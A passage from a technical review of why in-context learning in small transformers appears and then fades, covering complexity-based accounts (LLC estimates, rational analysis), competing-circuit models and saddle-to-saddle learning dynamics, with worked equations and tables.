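Lau and colleagues tested the LLC estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose true values are known from theory, and found it accurate. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss usually fell to nearly zero. The LLC can therefore distinguish between networks with similar training loss, which is necessary for explaining transience.

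Estimating the LLC by sampling has practical weaknesses. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume measure, partly because LLC sampling needs many passes through the data to settle and, away from a minimum, depends on an ad hoc term to keep the samples nearby. The choice of β is also a compromise. The theoretically recommended value of nβ is n/log n, which would be about 8 million if n were the 153.6 million sequences in one of Carroll and colleagues' training runs. They used 30 because they needed a value at which the estimates did not depend on the sampler's step size. At such a low value, the samples include parameters with noticeably higher loss, so the estimates describe a much wider neighbourhood than the vanishingly small one in the definition. Carroll and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every network,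 which makes comparisons between networks more trustworthy than the individual estimates.

### What the estimates showed

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC at the end of training for each value of M. They used the networks trained on few tasks, which had converged to dMMSE, to represent the memorising solution, and those trained on many tasks to represent ridge.

The LLC of the memorising networks rose with M. It began below the value for ridge and crossed it at around the values of M where transience begins, so memorisation becomes the more complex solution at about the same point. This is the most specific evidence for the account, because the method of estimating the LLC does not use novel-task error. For large M, the estimates converged to the value for a network trained on unlimited tasks, as expected if all these networks implement ridge.

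Above M = 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the memorising networks levelled off. Carroll and colleagues had expected it to keep rising, and suggest that these networks approximate dMMSE incompletely. If so, the estimates are for a cruder and perhaps simpler solution than the one in the theory. The account could still hold, because the loss gap was still shrinking, which is enough to delay the switch. But in this range the estimates don't support the claim that a growing complexity gap contributed to the delay.

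The prediction for high M is harder to check. No network above the threshold learned dMMSE, so there was no LLC measurement to confirm that dMMSE is much more complex than ridge there. The comparison at M = 32 has a similar gap. It requires the LLC of ridge on data from 32 tasks, but the value for ridge comes from networks trained on many tasks. The LLC depends on the data, so the two values could differ.

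The sampling was also least reliable for the final checkpoints of networks with low M, which matter most for the comparison. The average loss of the samples there had not fully settled. The drift was below 2 per cent in 22 of the 25 checkpoints that Carroll and colleagues examined, and the other three were among those that looked unsettled. Errors of this size probably don't matter for the overall rise, but they make it harder to say exactly where the lines cross.

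All these measurements come from fully trained networks, but the account concerns which solution a network adopts much earlier in training. A network may keep changing internally after it begins to behave like ridge or dMMSE, so its final LLC may differ from that of the solution that influenced it earlier. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC throughout training as well. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it spiked at around the step where novel-task error was lowest, as expected if a network were moving from a simple solution to a more complex one. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or absent, although the LLC stayed above that of the network with unlimited tasks. The LLC fell late in training in all the networks, which may have hidden a spike in these runs.

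### Predicting the outputs without looking inside

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar tradeoff without using the weights. It applies rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a task under limited resources. The paper treats training as gradually changing the probabilities of two strategies, memorising and generalising, and models the network's output as an average of their predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

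The experiments trained small transformers on linear regression, binary classification, and a task called balls and urns. In balls and urns, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network predicts the next draw from the previous ones. A generalising predictor counts the balls of each type seen so far and adds one to each count. A memorising predictor infers which of the M training urns the draws probably came from. M ranged from 4 to 4,096.

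The prior probability of a strategy depends on its complexity K:

prior probability ∝ 2^(−K^β)

Here β is a fitted number, unrelated to the β in the LLC estimator. Ideally K would be the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy, but no procedure can calculate that length in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote a program for each strategy, bundled it with any data it needs, compressed the bundle with each of four standard tools, and took the smallest size in bits as K. The memorising program's bundle grows with M because it includes a table of all the training tasks, which the generalising program doesn't need.

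The exponent β sets how heavily complexity counts. Suppose the compressed bundles take up 8,000 and 40,000 bits. With β = 1, the prior odds against memorising would be 2 to the power of 32,000, and no realistic amount of training could overcome them, but with β = 0.5 the odds would be 2 to the power of about 111.

Training then supplies evidence for whichever strategy has lower loss on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sample, but the loss of neural networks typically falls as a power of the amount of training, with diminishing returns. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore count N training steps as only γN^(1−α) effective samples, where α and γ are also fitted numbers. The result is

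log-odds for memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is the loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising predictor. ΔK is the difference between the two values of K^β, multiplied by log 2. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the model gives most of the weight to generalising. As N grows, the loss term overtakes it and the weight moves to memorising.

### How well the predictions fit

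Each of Wurgaft and colleagues' maps covers the course of 11 training runs with different values of M. For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs at 80 per cent of the points and checked the fit on the other 20 per cent. The fit was close across 72 maps with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes. In regression, the predictions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' outputs. The average agreement in classification was 0.92, and the average rank correlation in balls and urns was 0.97.

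Some of this success comes from choosing the right pair of predictors, because the network closely resembles one or the other over much of each map. Predicting when it moves between them is harder. Wurgaft and colleagues measured each network's position between the two predictors, from 0 for generalising to 1 for memorising, and compared it with their model's probability of memorising. The correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although they had not fitted the model to these positions. Park and colleagues had earlier described their Markov chain networks as blends of four strategies, but they fitted separate weights at every point, a method that can describe a change without predicting it. For one of these maps, that method would need more than 900 fitted numbers, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' model needs three.

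Removing any of the three fitted numbers made the predictions worse. Without β the penalty on complexity was much too strong, and without α memorisation came far too quickly. Matching the networks therefore depends on how each term grows, as well as on the tradeoff between loss and complexity. Because β is fitted, it can also change to fit results that the model doesn't explain. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' feed-forward layers, memorisation became more common and the fitted β fell. They suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less, but the model doesn't explain why.

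The model also leaves out the beginning of training. Its complexity term is strongest when N is zero, so taken literally it implies that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the model only after a network's outputs have come close to some blend of the two predictors, with a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb. The model can explain why a network that already generalises does so rather than memorising, and why it later changes, but not how it came to generalise.

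### How long the general solution lasts

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the training time at which the network should be halfway between the two strategies:

N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

As M increases, ΔK grows and ΔL shrinks, and the exponent magnifies both changes. If α were 0.5, halving the loss gap would quadruple the time to transience. In the earlier example, which used Carroll and colleagues' formula, halving the gap only slightly more than doubled the number of samples.

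Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time would grow faster than linearly with M, and tested this in balls and urns. They trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and for 10 million with 512. The observed times did grow faster than linearly and mostly followed the predicted curve, but the last two points departed from it because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than expected. These runs used a gradually falling learning rate. With a constant rate, networks tended to stop partway to the memorising predictor, which the model doesn't allow for when memorising has lower loss.

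Raventós and colleagues timed a different event, the point at which a regression network came closest to ridge, and found that the time to reach it grew only as about the square root of M. Their finding need not conflict with this result, because a network can begin to turn away from the generalising predictor fairly early and still take a very long time to get halfway to the memorising one. The partial forgetting that Panwar and colleagues saw at the end of their runs fits this picture.

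With very many tasks, the two predictors give almost the same answers, so ΔL approaches zero and N* can grow without limit. In practice, such a network would keep generalising however long it trained. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks kept getting closer to both predictors, but approached the memorising one faster. A network can therefore move towards memorisation while its answers are still getting closer to those of ridge regression.

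The range of settings in which transience appears strongly supports this kind of explanation. The networks for balls and urns had only one layer and never formed induction heads, yet they showed the same transience. An account based on how induction heads form and fade can't explain that result, but a tradeoff between loss and complexity can, because it applies to any pair of strategies. Because the model is this general, it doesn't identify which weights change or how gradient descent carries out the tradeoff, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge.

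### Two meanings of complexity

Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both say that generalising is simpler, but they measure simplicity differently. Carroll and colleagues use the LLC, which depends on a trained network's architecture, weights and data, so two networks with the same outputs can have different values. Wurgaft and colleagues use the compressed length of a program written to carry out a strategy, which is the same whichever network learns that strategy. They can therefore calculate it directly for ridge and dMMSE, which lets them make numerical predictions. Carroll and colleagues can measure a solution's LLC only after a network has learned it.

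Both measures are related to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the LLC with minimum description length, an approach that judges models by how compactly they can be encoded. But for the LLC, the description is of the network's weights, and its length depends on how precisely they must be specified. A strategy that takes a few lines of Python could require many finely tuned weights in a transformer, and the reverse is also possible.

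The complexity penalty also differs between the two formulas. In Watanabe's expansion it is λ log n, which keeps growing during learning, but more slowly than the loss term. In Wurgaft and colleagues' model it is fixed from the start, and the evidence gradually outgrows it. Either formula can produce a switch from a simple solution to an accurate one, so observing such a switch doesn't show which is right.

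Compressed length and the LLC differ more clearly as the number of tasks, M, changes. Adding tasks always lengthens the memorising program, because its table gets longer, whereas the measured LLC of the memorising networks levelled off above 32 tasks. With only a few tasks, dMMSE has a lower LLC than ridge, which explains why those networks memorise without first approaching ridge. Compressed length does not reflect this advantage, because the programs for the two strategies are about equally long when there are few tasks.

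This caused trouble in the classification experiments with 16-dimensional items. The networks memorised when there were few tasks, but the model didn't strongly favour memorising, because the two predictors had almost the same loss and almost the same compressed length. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five to fit these three maps, and the model still gave memorising too little weight at some low values of M. Copying a label from the context was apparently harder for a transformer than storing a few labels, and the length of the Python code didn't reflect that. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that measures of how many parameters a network effectively uses, such as the LLC, could improve this part of their model.

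## The account from racing and competing circuits

The second family of explanations starts from how quickly gradient descent can build the circuit behind a strategy, which also affects how hard that strategy is for a transformer. Circuits in the same network are trained on the same loss, so as one improves, less error remains to train the others. The simplest models treat the circuits as separate, but the most detailed study found that they share half of their parts.

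### Two circuits that share only the loss

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer to label M random vectors, each of which had a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each input contained 100 labelled vectors, followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The network could learn in context, by copying the label from the input, or memorise all M labels. It memorised when M was well under 10,000 and learned in context when M was well over 10,000.

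To explain the change, they built a smaller model in which two circuits each produce a score for the label, and the scores are added. A feed-forward network, which receives only the final item, memorises. An attention head copies, and is described by two numbers, its sharpness s and its strength v. The sharpness sets how much attention goes to the matching item. Among 100 items, the match gets 1 per cent of the attention at s = 0, 60 per cent at s = 5 and 97 per cent at s = 8. The strength sets how much the copied label counts in the total score.

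Both numbers start near zero, and at first they change as follows:

dv/dt = (g/C)(eˢ − κv)

ds/dt = (g/C) v eˢ

Here C is the number of items in the context, g is the average probability that the memorising circuit gives to the wrong label, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Since g starts at one half, g/C starts at about 1/200 and growth is slow at first. But v and s speed up each other's growth, so in-context learning appears abruptly after a long flat stretch. If g stays at one half, the wait is proportional to C e^(−s₀), where s₀ is the starting value of s.

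Memorisation slows this process by reducing g. If the feed-forward network learns nearly all the labels first, almost no error remains and the head never forms. The head has little effect on memorisation until it has formed, so the outcome depends on which circuit finishes first. In separate experiments, the time feed-forward networks took to memorise M items grew roughly as M^0.7. Setting this time equal to the time the head takes to form predicts a threshold for M proportional to C^1.43. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

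The feed-forward network, trained alone, could memorise 10,000 items almost perfectly, so the threshold is not a limit on memory. But memorising them took longer than the head took to form. Near the threshold, the random starting weights determine the outcome, because the time the head takes to form depends exponentially on s₀. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, most networks either learned in context fairly early or never did.

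A chance imbalance in the labels also helps the head form. In a random context, one label is usually a little more common than the other, and the answer is slightly more likely to be that label. A head that spreads its attention evenly can already use this imbalance, which pushes v upwards before the head can match anything. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 items with each label, many runs never learned in context, as their model predicted. How fast a circuit forms can depend on a cue that the finished solution doesn't use.

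Once the head has formed, it removes most of the error and memorisation slows by a factor of about eᵛ. It still continues, but in this model that isn't enough to remove in-context learning. Without a further pressure, v just keeps growing more and more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy therefore add L2 regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2)v² that discourages large values of v. The strength then settles where

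v eᵛ = c/λ

and c measures how much error memorisation alone would leave. It starts at about 1 and falls as the feed-forward network learns. With λ = 0.001, v is 5.2 when c is 1, 1.7 when c is 0.01, and 0.6 when c is 0.001. In-context learning fades when c becomes about as small as λ. At v = 5.2 memorisation runs about 190 times more slowly than it would without the head, so this can take very long.

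The full one-layer transformer also lost in-context learning only when they regularised the attention head more heavily than the feed-forward network. Their explanation of this loss therefore depends on the uneven penalty, since recall has no advantage in the training loss itself. This leaves other cases unexplained, such as the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, who mention no regularisation in their training setup but still saw in-context learning fade. The model also cannot produce Singh and colleagues' hybrid strategy, because its memorising circuit never receives the context.

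### A gate that follows accuracy

In the model of Chan and colleagues, recall can win because it becomes more accurate. The model combines two predictors:

prediction = α × recall + (1 − α) × in-context prediction

Recall is a table with a separate entry for every item. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the final one. The gate α can differ for every input, and it learns to select whichever predictor has the lower error on new samples. Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient methods can learn such a gate, with average loss approaching that of the best choice in hindsight.

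The table improves with every example of an item. If there are k possible labels and the table has seen n examples, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

((k − 1)/2) × (log n)/n

The in-context predictor can't improve indefinitely, because its attention has limited sharpness and always puts some weight on irrelevant labels. Suppose there are ten possible labels and eight labelled items in the context, four of them irrelevant. With the sharpness limit that Chan and colleagues use in their illustration, the in-context loss can't fall below about 0.13. The bound on the table's loss drops below this after roughly 200 examples. Items that appear often reach this point early, so the model switches to recall at different times for different items.

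A test of this account used a two-layer transformer trained on five common classes, which made up 90 per cent of the samples, and five rare ones. In-context learning faded sooner for the common classes, so for a while the network used recall for those and the context for the rare ones. In-context learning lasted longer when there were 95 rare classes. Noise in the inputs makes recall harder, and with enough noise in-context learning did not fade at all.

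A similar pattern appeared with handwritten characters. The network saw each of 20 common characters about 200 times within the first 200 training steps, and in-context learning never appeared for them. For the 1,603 rare characters, which needed about 100,000 steps to reach the same count, in-context learning appeared and then faded. Contrary to the model, when the images were very noisy, the transformer lost in-context learning even though a network trained only for recall never became more accurate than one trained for in-context learning.

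Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on where eight people live. They then gave a different, invented city for each person in the prompt. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model gave the memorised city for two of the eight people and neither city for two others. This is evidence that stored facts can override the context. However, the fine-tuning data forced the model to memorise, so the result is not evidence that a model would make the same switch if its training data allowed it to either memorise or use the context.

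The gate model assumes that a usable in-context predictor is available early on, and its guarantees don't account for the difficulty of learning one. It also doesn't predict what happens when every context contains a match and both in-context learning and recall can be perfect. When Chan and colleagues trained on such data for millions of steps, in-context learning weakened on characters but persisted on artificial vectors. Their theory would predict the outcome if they knew which strategy ends up slightly better. They couldn't measure this because a transformer trained on data meant for in-context learning may learn recall instead.

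### How the hybrid strategy works

Singh and colleagues studied this unresolved case. Their network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers, and it learned 12,800 characters. Between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, in-context learning coexisted with a hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid.

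By the end of training, the network's stored associations let it choose the correct label 98.7 per cent of the time when that label was one of the two in the context but appeared next to the wrong drawing. When the correct label was missing from the context and the network had to choose among all 12,800, it was right only 0.08 per cent of the time.

The second-layer heads attend directly from the final drawing to its character's label, wherever that label is in the context, and copy it to the output. When Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend to one label or the other, the output almost always matched that label. No head attends only to the correct label, which gets about 80 per cent of the attention on average. Sharpening one head's attention made that head more accurate on its own but often made the whole network worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the 12,800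 associations jointly, though they call the evidence preliminary.

The hybrid needs only one layer, but in this two-layer network it relied on both. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads match against reduced accuracy on the hybrid test to 57.5 per cent, and removing its contribution to what they copy reduced it to 59.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. This unnecessary dependence on the first layer suggested that the hybrid used parts of the induction circuit.

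### Changing one layer at a time

Giving earlier networks the final second layer had left their behaviour largely unchanged. Singh and colleagues also took the first layer from one checkpoint and put it into all the later ones, and the network's behaviour hardly changed from that checkpoint on. If the first layer came from the period when in-context learning was dominant, networks with a much later second layer still followed the context. The switch therefore took place almost entirely in the first layer.

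In-context learning relies on first-layer heads that attend to the drawing just before each label. Later in training, these heads attend to the label itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe the heads then convert the label into something like a typical drawing of its character, which the second layer can still compare with the final drawing, but they could not verify this directly.

On this account, the two strategies cooperate in the second layer, because improving the comparison helps both. They compete in the first layer, because a head has a fixed amount of attention, so attending more to the label leaves less for the previous drawing.

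### In-context learning with and without an alternative

Sharing a layer could also explain why in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues tested this by reassigning the labels at random in every input, so that only in-context learning could work. The network's loss stayed on a plateau and it learned very slowly, although in-context learning had appeared quickly on the ordinary data. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data and held that layer fixed.

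That second layer came from a network that had learned in context earlier, so it might have kept something from that period. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve, with the correct label always present but next to the wrong drawing. Its second layer also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million inputs into training. Before that, the layer wasn't developed enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

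These experiments show that a layer built for the hybrid can serve in-context learning. The order of events in an ordinary run is less clear. There, in-context learning was already strong after about 3 million inputs, well before the hybrid-only network had a usable second layer. Both strategies therefore probably contributed to building the layer at the same time, rather than the hybrid building it first and in-context learning reusing it later.

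Singh and colleagues also took networks from various points in the hybrid-only run and continued training them on ordinary data, which allow both strategies. Networks from early in the run went through a period of in-context learning before returning to the hybrid, while those from late in the run kept the hybrid throughout.

When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed almost as usual, so in-context learning is not a necessary step towards it. In another experiment, they identified the three first-layer heads that in-context learning relied on and retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later and using other heads, so it didn't depend on lucky initial weights in those three.

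How far this applies to other architectures is uncertain. In-context learning appeared in the two-layer attention-only network only with one particular way of encoding positions, which larger networks don't need. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers and used five drawings per character instead of 20, in-context learning faded and then came back, so it is hard to say which strategy is the final one in such networks.

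### A loss with four vectors

Singh and colleagues give three conditions for a temporary strategy: it must lower the loss, lie close to the path towards the final strategy, and form faster than that strategy does. They put these conditions into a toy model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

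The starred vectors are fixed targets. The expression a⊗b⊗c stands for the table of all products of one entry from a, one from b and one from c, and ‖·‖² is the average of a table's squared entries.

The norm in the first bracket is the error of in-context learning, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid. Each error becomes small only when all three of its vectors are right, so it plateaus and then drops suddenly. The vectors b and c appear in both errors and represent the shared second layer, while a and d represent the two roles of the first layer.

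Because the errors are multiplied, success with either strategy lowers the loss. If μ were zero, a perfect solution of either kind would make the product zero. With μ = 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a tenth of the hybrid's error, so the hybrid eventually has the advantage. The last term, with α = 0.1, represents competition. It is zero only if a or d is zero, so keeping both raises the loss.

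The difference in speed comes from the sizes of the vectors. Singh and colleagues gave a, b and c 20 entries each and gave d 160. Because the errors are averages over all entries, each entry of d has less influence on the loss, so d learns more slowly.

Once b and c are right, the model can be simplified further. Suppose that a is p times its target and d is q times its target, and that the target tables have an average squared entry of 1. The loss is then

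L = ((1 − p)² + 0.1)(1 − q)² + 0.1p²q²

In-context learning forms first, so p = 1 and q = 0. The loss is 0.1, and it still slopes downwards in the direction of larger q. If a adjusts quickly as d slowly grows, p settles at the value with the lowest loss for each q:

| Strength of d (q) | Strength of a (p) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
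| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In-context learning remains almost intact for a long time while the hybrid grows, then collapses over a fairly short range of q for two reasons. The slope that holds a at its target is proportional to the hybrid's remaining error, so it vanishes as d improves. At the same time, the penalty for keeping both vectors grows and pushes a towards zero. The loss falls at every step, so gradient descent has no loss barrier to cross when it leaves the in-context solution.

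The full simulations behaved this way from most random starting points, although a few never left the initial plateau. Just as in-context learning formed, the hybrid's error also rose briefly before it continued to fall, an effect that Singh and colleagues had not built in on purpose. When they rechecked their transformer, they found a similar bump in its loss on the hybrid test. They don't fully understand the cause, but the match makes the toy model more credible.

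The model assumes the hybrid's final advantage, through μ, so it doesn't explain it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the matching step. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing with a label that never varies. In-context learning did persist when they made the two drawings identical. The model also can't separate the effects of speed and complexity, because the slower strategy also has more parameters to learn.

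### How an early lead slows the other circuit

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits that generalise and memorise on Markov chains by removing one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous state, so every position contains information about two neighbouring states. When the network generalises, the second layer contains an induction head, which here averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

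When the network memorises, the second layer spreads its attention across the whole sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. It works in three steps:

1. The first feed-forward block turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers.
2. The second attention layer averages these lists into one, called the task vector, which indicates which training chain produced the sequence.
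3. The second feed-forward block combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the next state.

To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the chain the vector came from. Both circuits depend on the same information from the first layer and differ in the second, whereas with the characters the second layer stayed the same and the first changed.

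To explain why one circuit develops instead of the other, they treat the network's prediction as a mixture:

prediction = θ × prediction of circuit A + (1 − θ) × prediction of circuit B

Training moves the gate θ towards whichever circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability. The gate also scales each circuit's gradient, by θ for A and by 1 − θ for B. These factors are equal at θ = 0.5, but if A gets slightly ahead and θ rises to 0.9, A's factor is nine times B's, so A tends to improve faster and its lead grows. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, a small early lead can determine which one develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

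This fits the sharp lower edge of the range in which generalisation is temporary. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but forming the induction head does not, so the memorising circuit gets ahead only below the edge. Changing how quickly either circuit forms moved this edge in the predicted direction. However, Gibson and colleagues offer the mixture only as an intuition and did not fit θ to a trained network.

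Taken to its extreme, the gating argument would make the first circuit permanent. For generalisation to be temporary, the memorising circuit must still receive some gradient and be able to reach a lower loss. It then improves slowly until it predicts the training chains better than the induction head does, and the gate shifts back to it. With too many chains, it may never overtake the induction head. In a reduced version of the task recognition head, the number of chains at which memorising stopped being better than generalising rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. This number fell tenfold when Gibson and colleagues removed one layer from the block that reads the vector.

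### Speed and final loss

A temporary solution appears because it is learned faster than its competitor, and it disappears because the competitor reaches a lower final loss. Two results from Singh and colleagues show that transience requires both conditions. With μ = 0 in the toy model, in-context learning is still learned faster but no longer has a higher final loss, so it appears and persists. In the transformer that had already learned the hybrid thoroughly, the hybrid kept its advantage in final loss, but in-context learning had lost its head start and never appeared.

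Nguyen and Reddy's model is an exception, because a penalty on the attention head makes the transient circuit disappear. But with this regularisation, training minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty, and recall still gives the lower total.

Speed also affects how long the temporary solution lasts, because a strong early circuit removes most of the error that would train its replacement. This effect appears as the factor eᵛ in Nguyen and Reddy's model, as the factor 1 − θ in the gating argument, and as the toy model's first bracket, which shrinks to 0.1. A slower circuit with a slightly lower final loss can therefore take a very long time to replace the early one, even if it could form quickly on its own.

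One experiment by Gibson and colleagues is harder to explain as a race between separate circuits. They forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head. The usual map of four strategies still appeared if the network's internal vectors were about long enough to hold a chain's full table of probabilities. A task recognition head can generalise when trained on enough chains and memorise when trained on fewer, so the change from one strategy to the other may not require two different circuits.

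## The account from learning one solution piece by piece

If one circuit can both generalise and memorise, a network may never switch solutions. It might build a single solution throughout training, and generalise for a time because the parts it learns first also work on new tasks. This account has to explain why the network learns the parts one after another, and why a later part would harm performance on new tasks. A two-layer linear network is simple enough to show both in a few lines of calculation.

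### One component at a time

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by another. It can learn only linear maps, and any linear map can be split into components. Each component responds to one input pattern, produces one output pattern, and has a strength s.

Let a be the first-layer weight on a component's input pattern and b the second-layer weight on its output pattern. The network then reproduces the component with strength u = ab. If the input patterns are uncorrelated and vary equally, the component adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

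da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

which is what the equations in Zhang and colleagues reduce to for one component. By the product rule,

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u)

The squares a² and b² grow at the same rate, so if a and b start equal they stay equal. Then a² + b² = 2ab = 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow near u = 0, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. It speeds up as u rises and stops at u = s. The result is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

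t = log(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 3 reaches half height at time 1.33 and a component of strength 1 at time 3.45. Neither later falls, because du/dt is positive whenever u lies between 0 and s.

Smaller starting weights keep the stages further apart. With u₀ = 0.000001, the two times become 2.49 and 6.91, so the gap grows from 2.1 to 4.4. In the loss landscape, the network starts near a saddle where it computes almost nothing, passes near another saddle where it has learned only the strong component, and ends at the minimum.

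Weights that start out random take time to line up with the patterns, but Zhang and colleagues show that they do so before they become large if their starting size ε is small. Let s₁ and s₂ be the largest and second-largest strengths. When the weights along the strongest pattern reach ordinary size, the others are still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For strengths of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01.

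### A score that falls though nothing is lost

Suppose we test this network on data where the first component's target is still 3 but the second's is 0. Each error below is the sum of squared differences between the targets and the values the network has learned.

| Time | Component of strength 3 | Component of strength 1 | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
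| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.92 |
| Much later | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test error falls from 9 to about 0.006 and then climbs towards 1, while the training error only falls. The network keeps everything it had learned but adds the second component, which raises the test error. Setting that component back to zero would restore the low test error without retraining. The two error curves alone would wrongly suggest that the network had found a general solution and then abandoned it.

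The effect depends on the shared component being the strong one. If the training and test data had shared the weak component instead, the test error would have risen from 1 to about 9.8 without first falling, then settled at 9. This kind of transience occurs only if the structure that carries over to new data is the one the network learns fastest.

### How far the staged picture extends

Zhang and colleagues prove two facts about the loss landscape of networks whose units are neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that slide over an image). Both facts also hold for deep networks.

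A flat point in a narrow network's loss landscape has a matching flat point in every wider network. For example, a network might have a single neuron that does as well as one neuron can. If we add a copy with the same incoming weights and split the outgoing weight between the two, the output doesn't change and the slope is still zero. Adding a neuron that is switched off works too. A wide network's landscape therefore contains the best solutions of all the narrower networks, and under mild conditions these points are saddles.

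The other fact is that identical units receive identical updates, so they stay identical. While many of its units are identical or switched off, a network behaves like a narrower one. Together, the two facts provide routes from saddle to saddle along which the network gains one effective unit at a time.

The argument that gradient descent follows these routes is partly heuristic. Zhang and colleagues analyse two-layer networks in which a unit's response is either linear or quadratic in its incoming weights. In the linear case, the stages occur at different times because of the data, as in the example with strengths 3 and 1. The quadratic case includes linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention that doesn't turn its match scores into proportions. Here the timing of the stages depends on the random starting weights. A unit's weight v near zero grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so a small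 lead widens quickly. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the second has reached only 0.004 when the first reaches 1.

This difference implies that adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting weights are then closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect. Simulations confirmed this prediction.

For other networks, the theory is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues expect that networks with tanh neurons, whose response levels off at both ends, do not generally move from saddle to saddle, and neither do networks with large random starting weights. For networks with more than two layers, they offer simulations and a conjecture about the dynamics. Kumar and Haupt (2025) say in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that establishing the pattern for the whole of training is an open problem, especially in deeper networks.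 Many results cover only the start of training. For example, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) examines how a deep network leaves its first saddle.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof for one nonlinear case, two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. At each jump, one neuron switches on, fits every training point it responds to, and then stays fixed, so training in this setting adds structure without removing any. But the proof requires training inputs at right angles to one another and starting weights that shrink towards zero.

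A target with several features does not always produce several stages. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analysed deep networks with smooth neurons and a single output number. Several features of the target left the first saddle together, growing in fixed proportions. The length of the first plateau depended on how many layers started with small weights of size ε. With two such layers, it grew only as log(1/ε), but with four it grew as 1/ε², so cutting ε by a factor of ten made the plateau a hundred times longer.

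None of this yet explains transience in in-context learning. Linear attention, the form of attention that theorists have analysed most, cannot express the memorising predictor in the regression task, so, as Turnbull and Simon point out, it cannot lose its ability to generalise in the usual way.

### How a transformer leaves the one-point plateau

Gibson and colleagues worked out one step of this kind in a model much closer to a real transformer. In their Markov chain networks, a long plateau at 1-Gen, which counts single states, ends in an abrupt switch to 2-Gen, which counts pairs. To explain the switch, they considered an unlimited supply of chains, in which case no state is special and many of the transformer's weights must be equal. This let them reduce a two-layer attention-only network to eight numbers, plus how strongly it attends to particular positions.

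Only two quantities drove the switch. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β measures how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose stored previous state matches the current one. When both are large, the network has an induction head.

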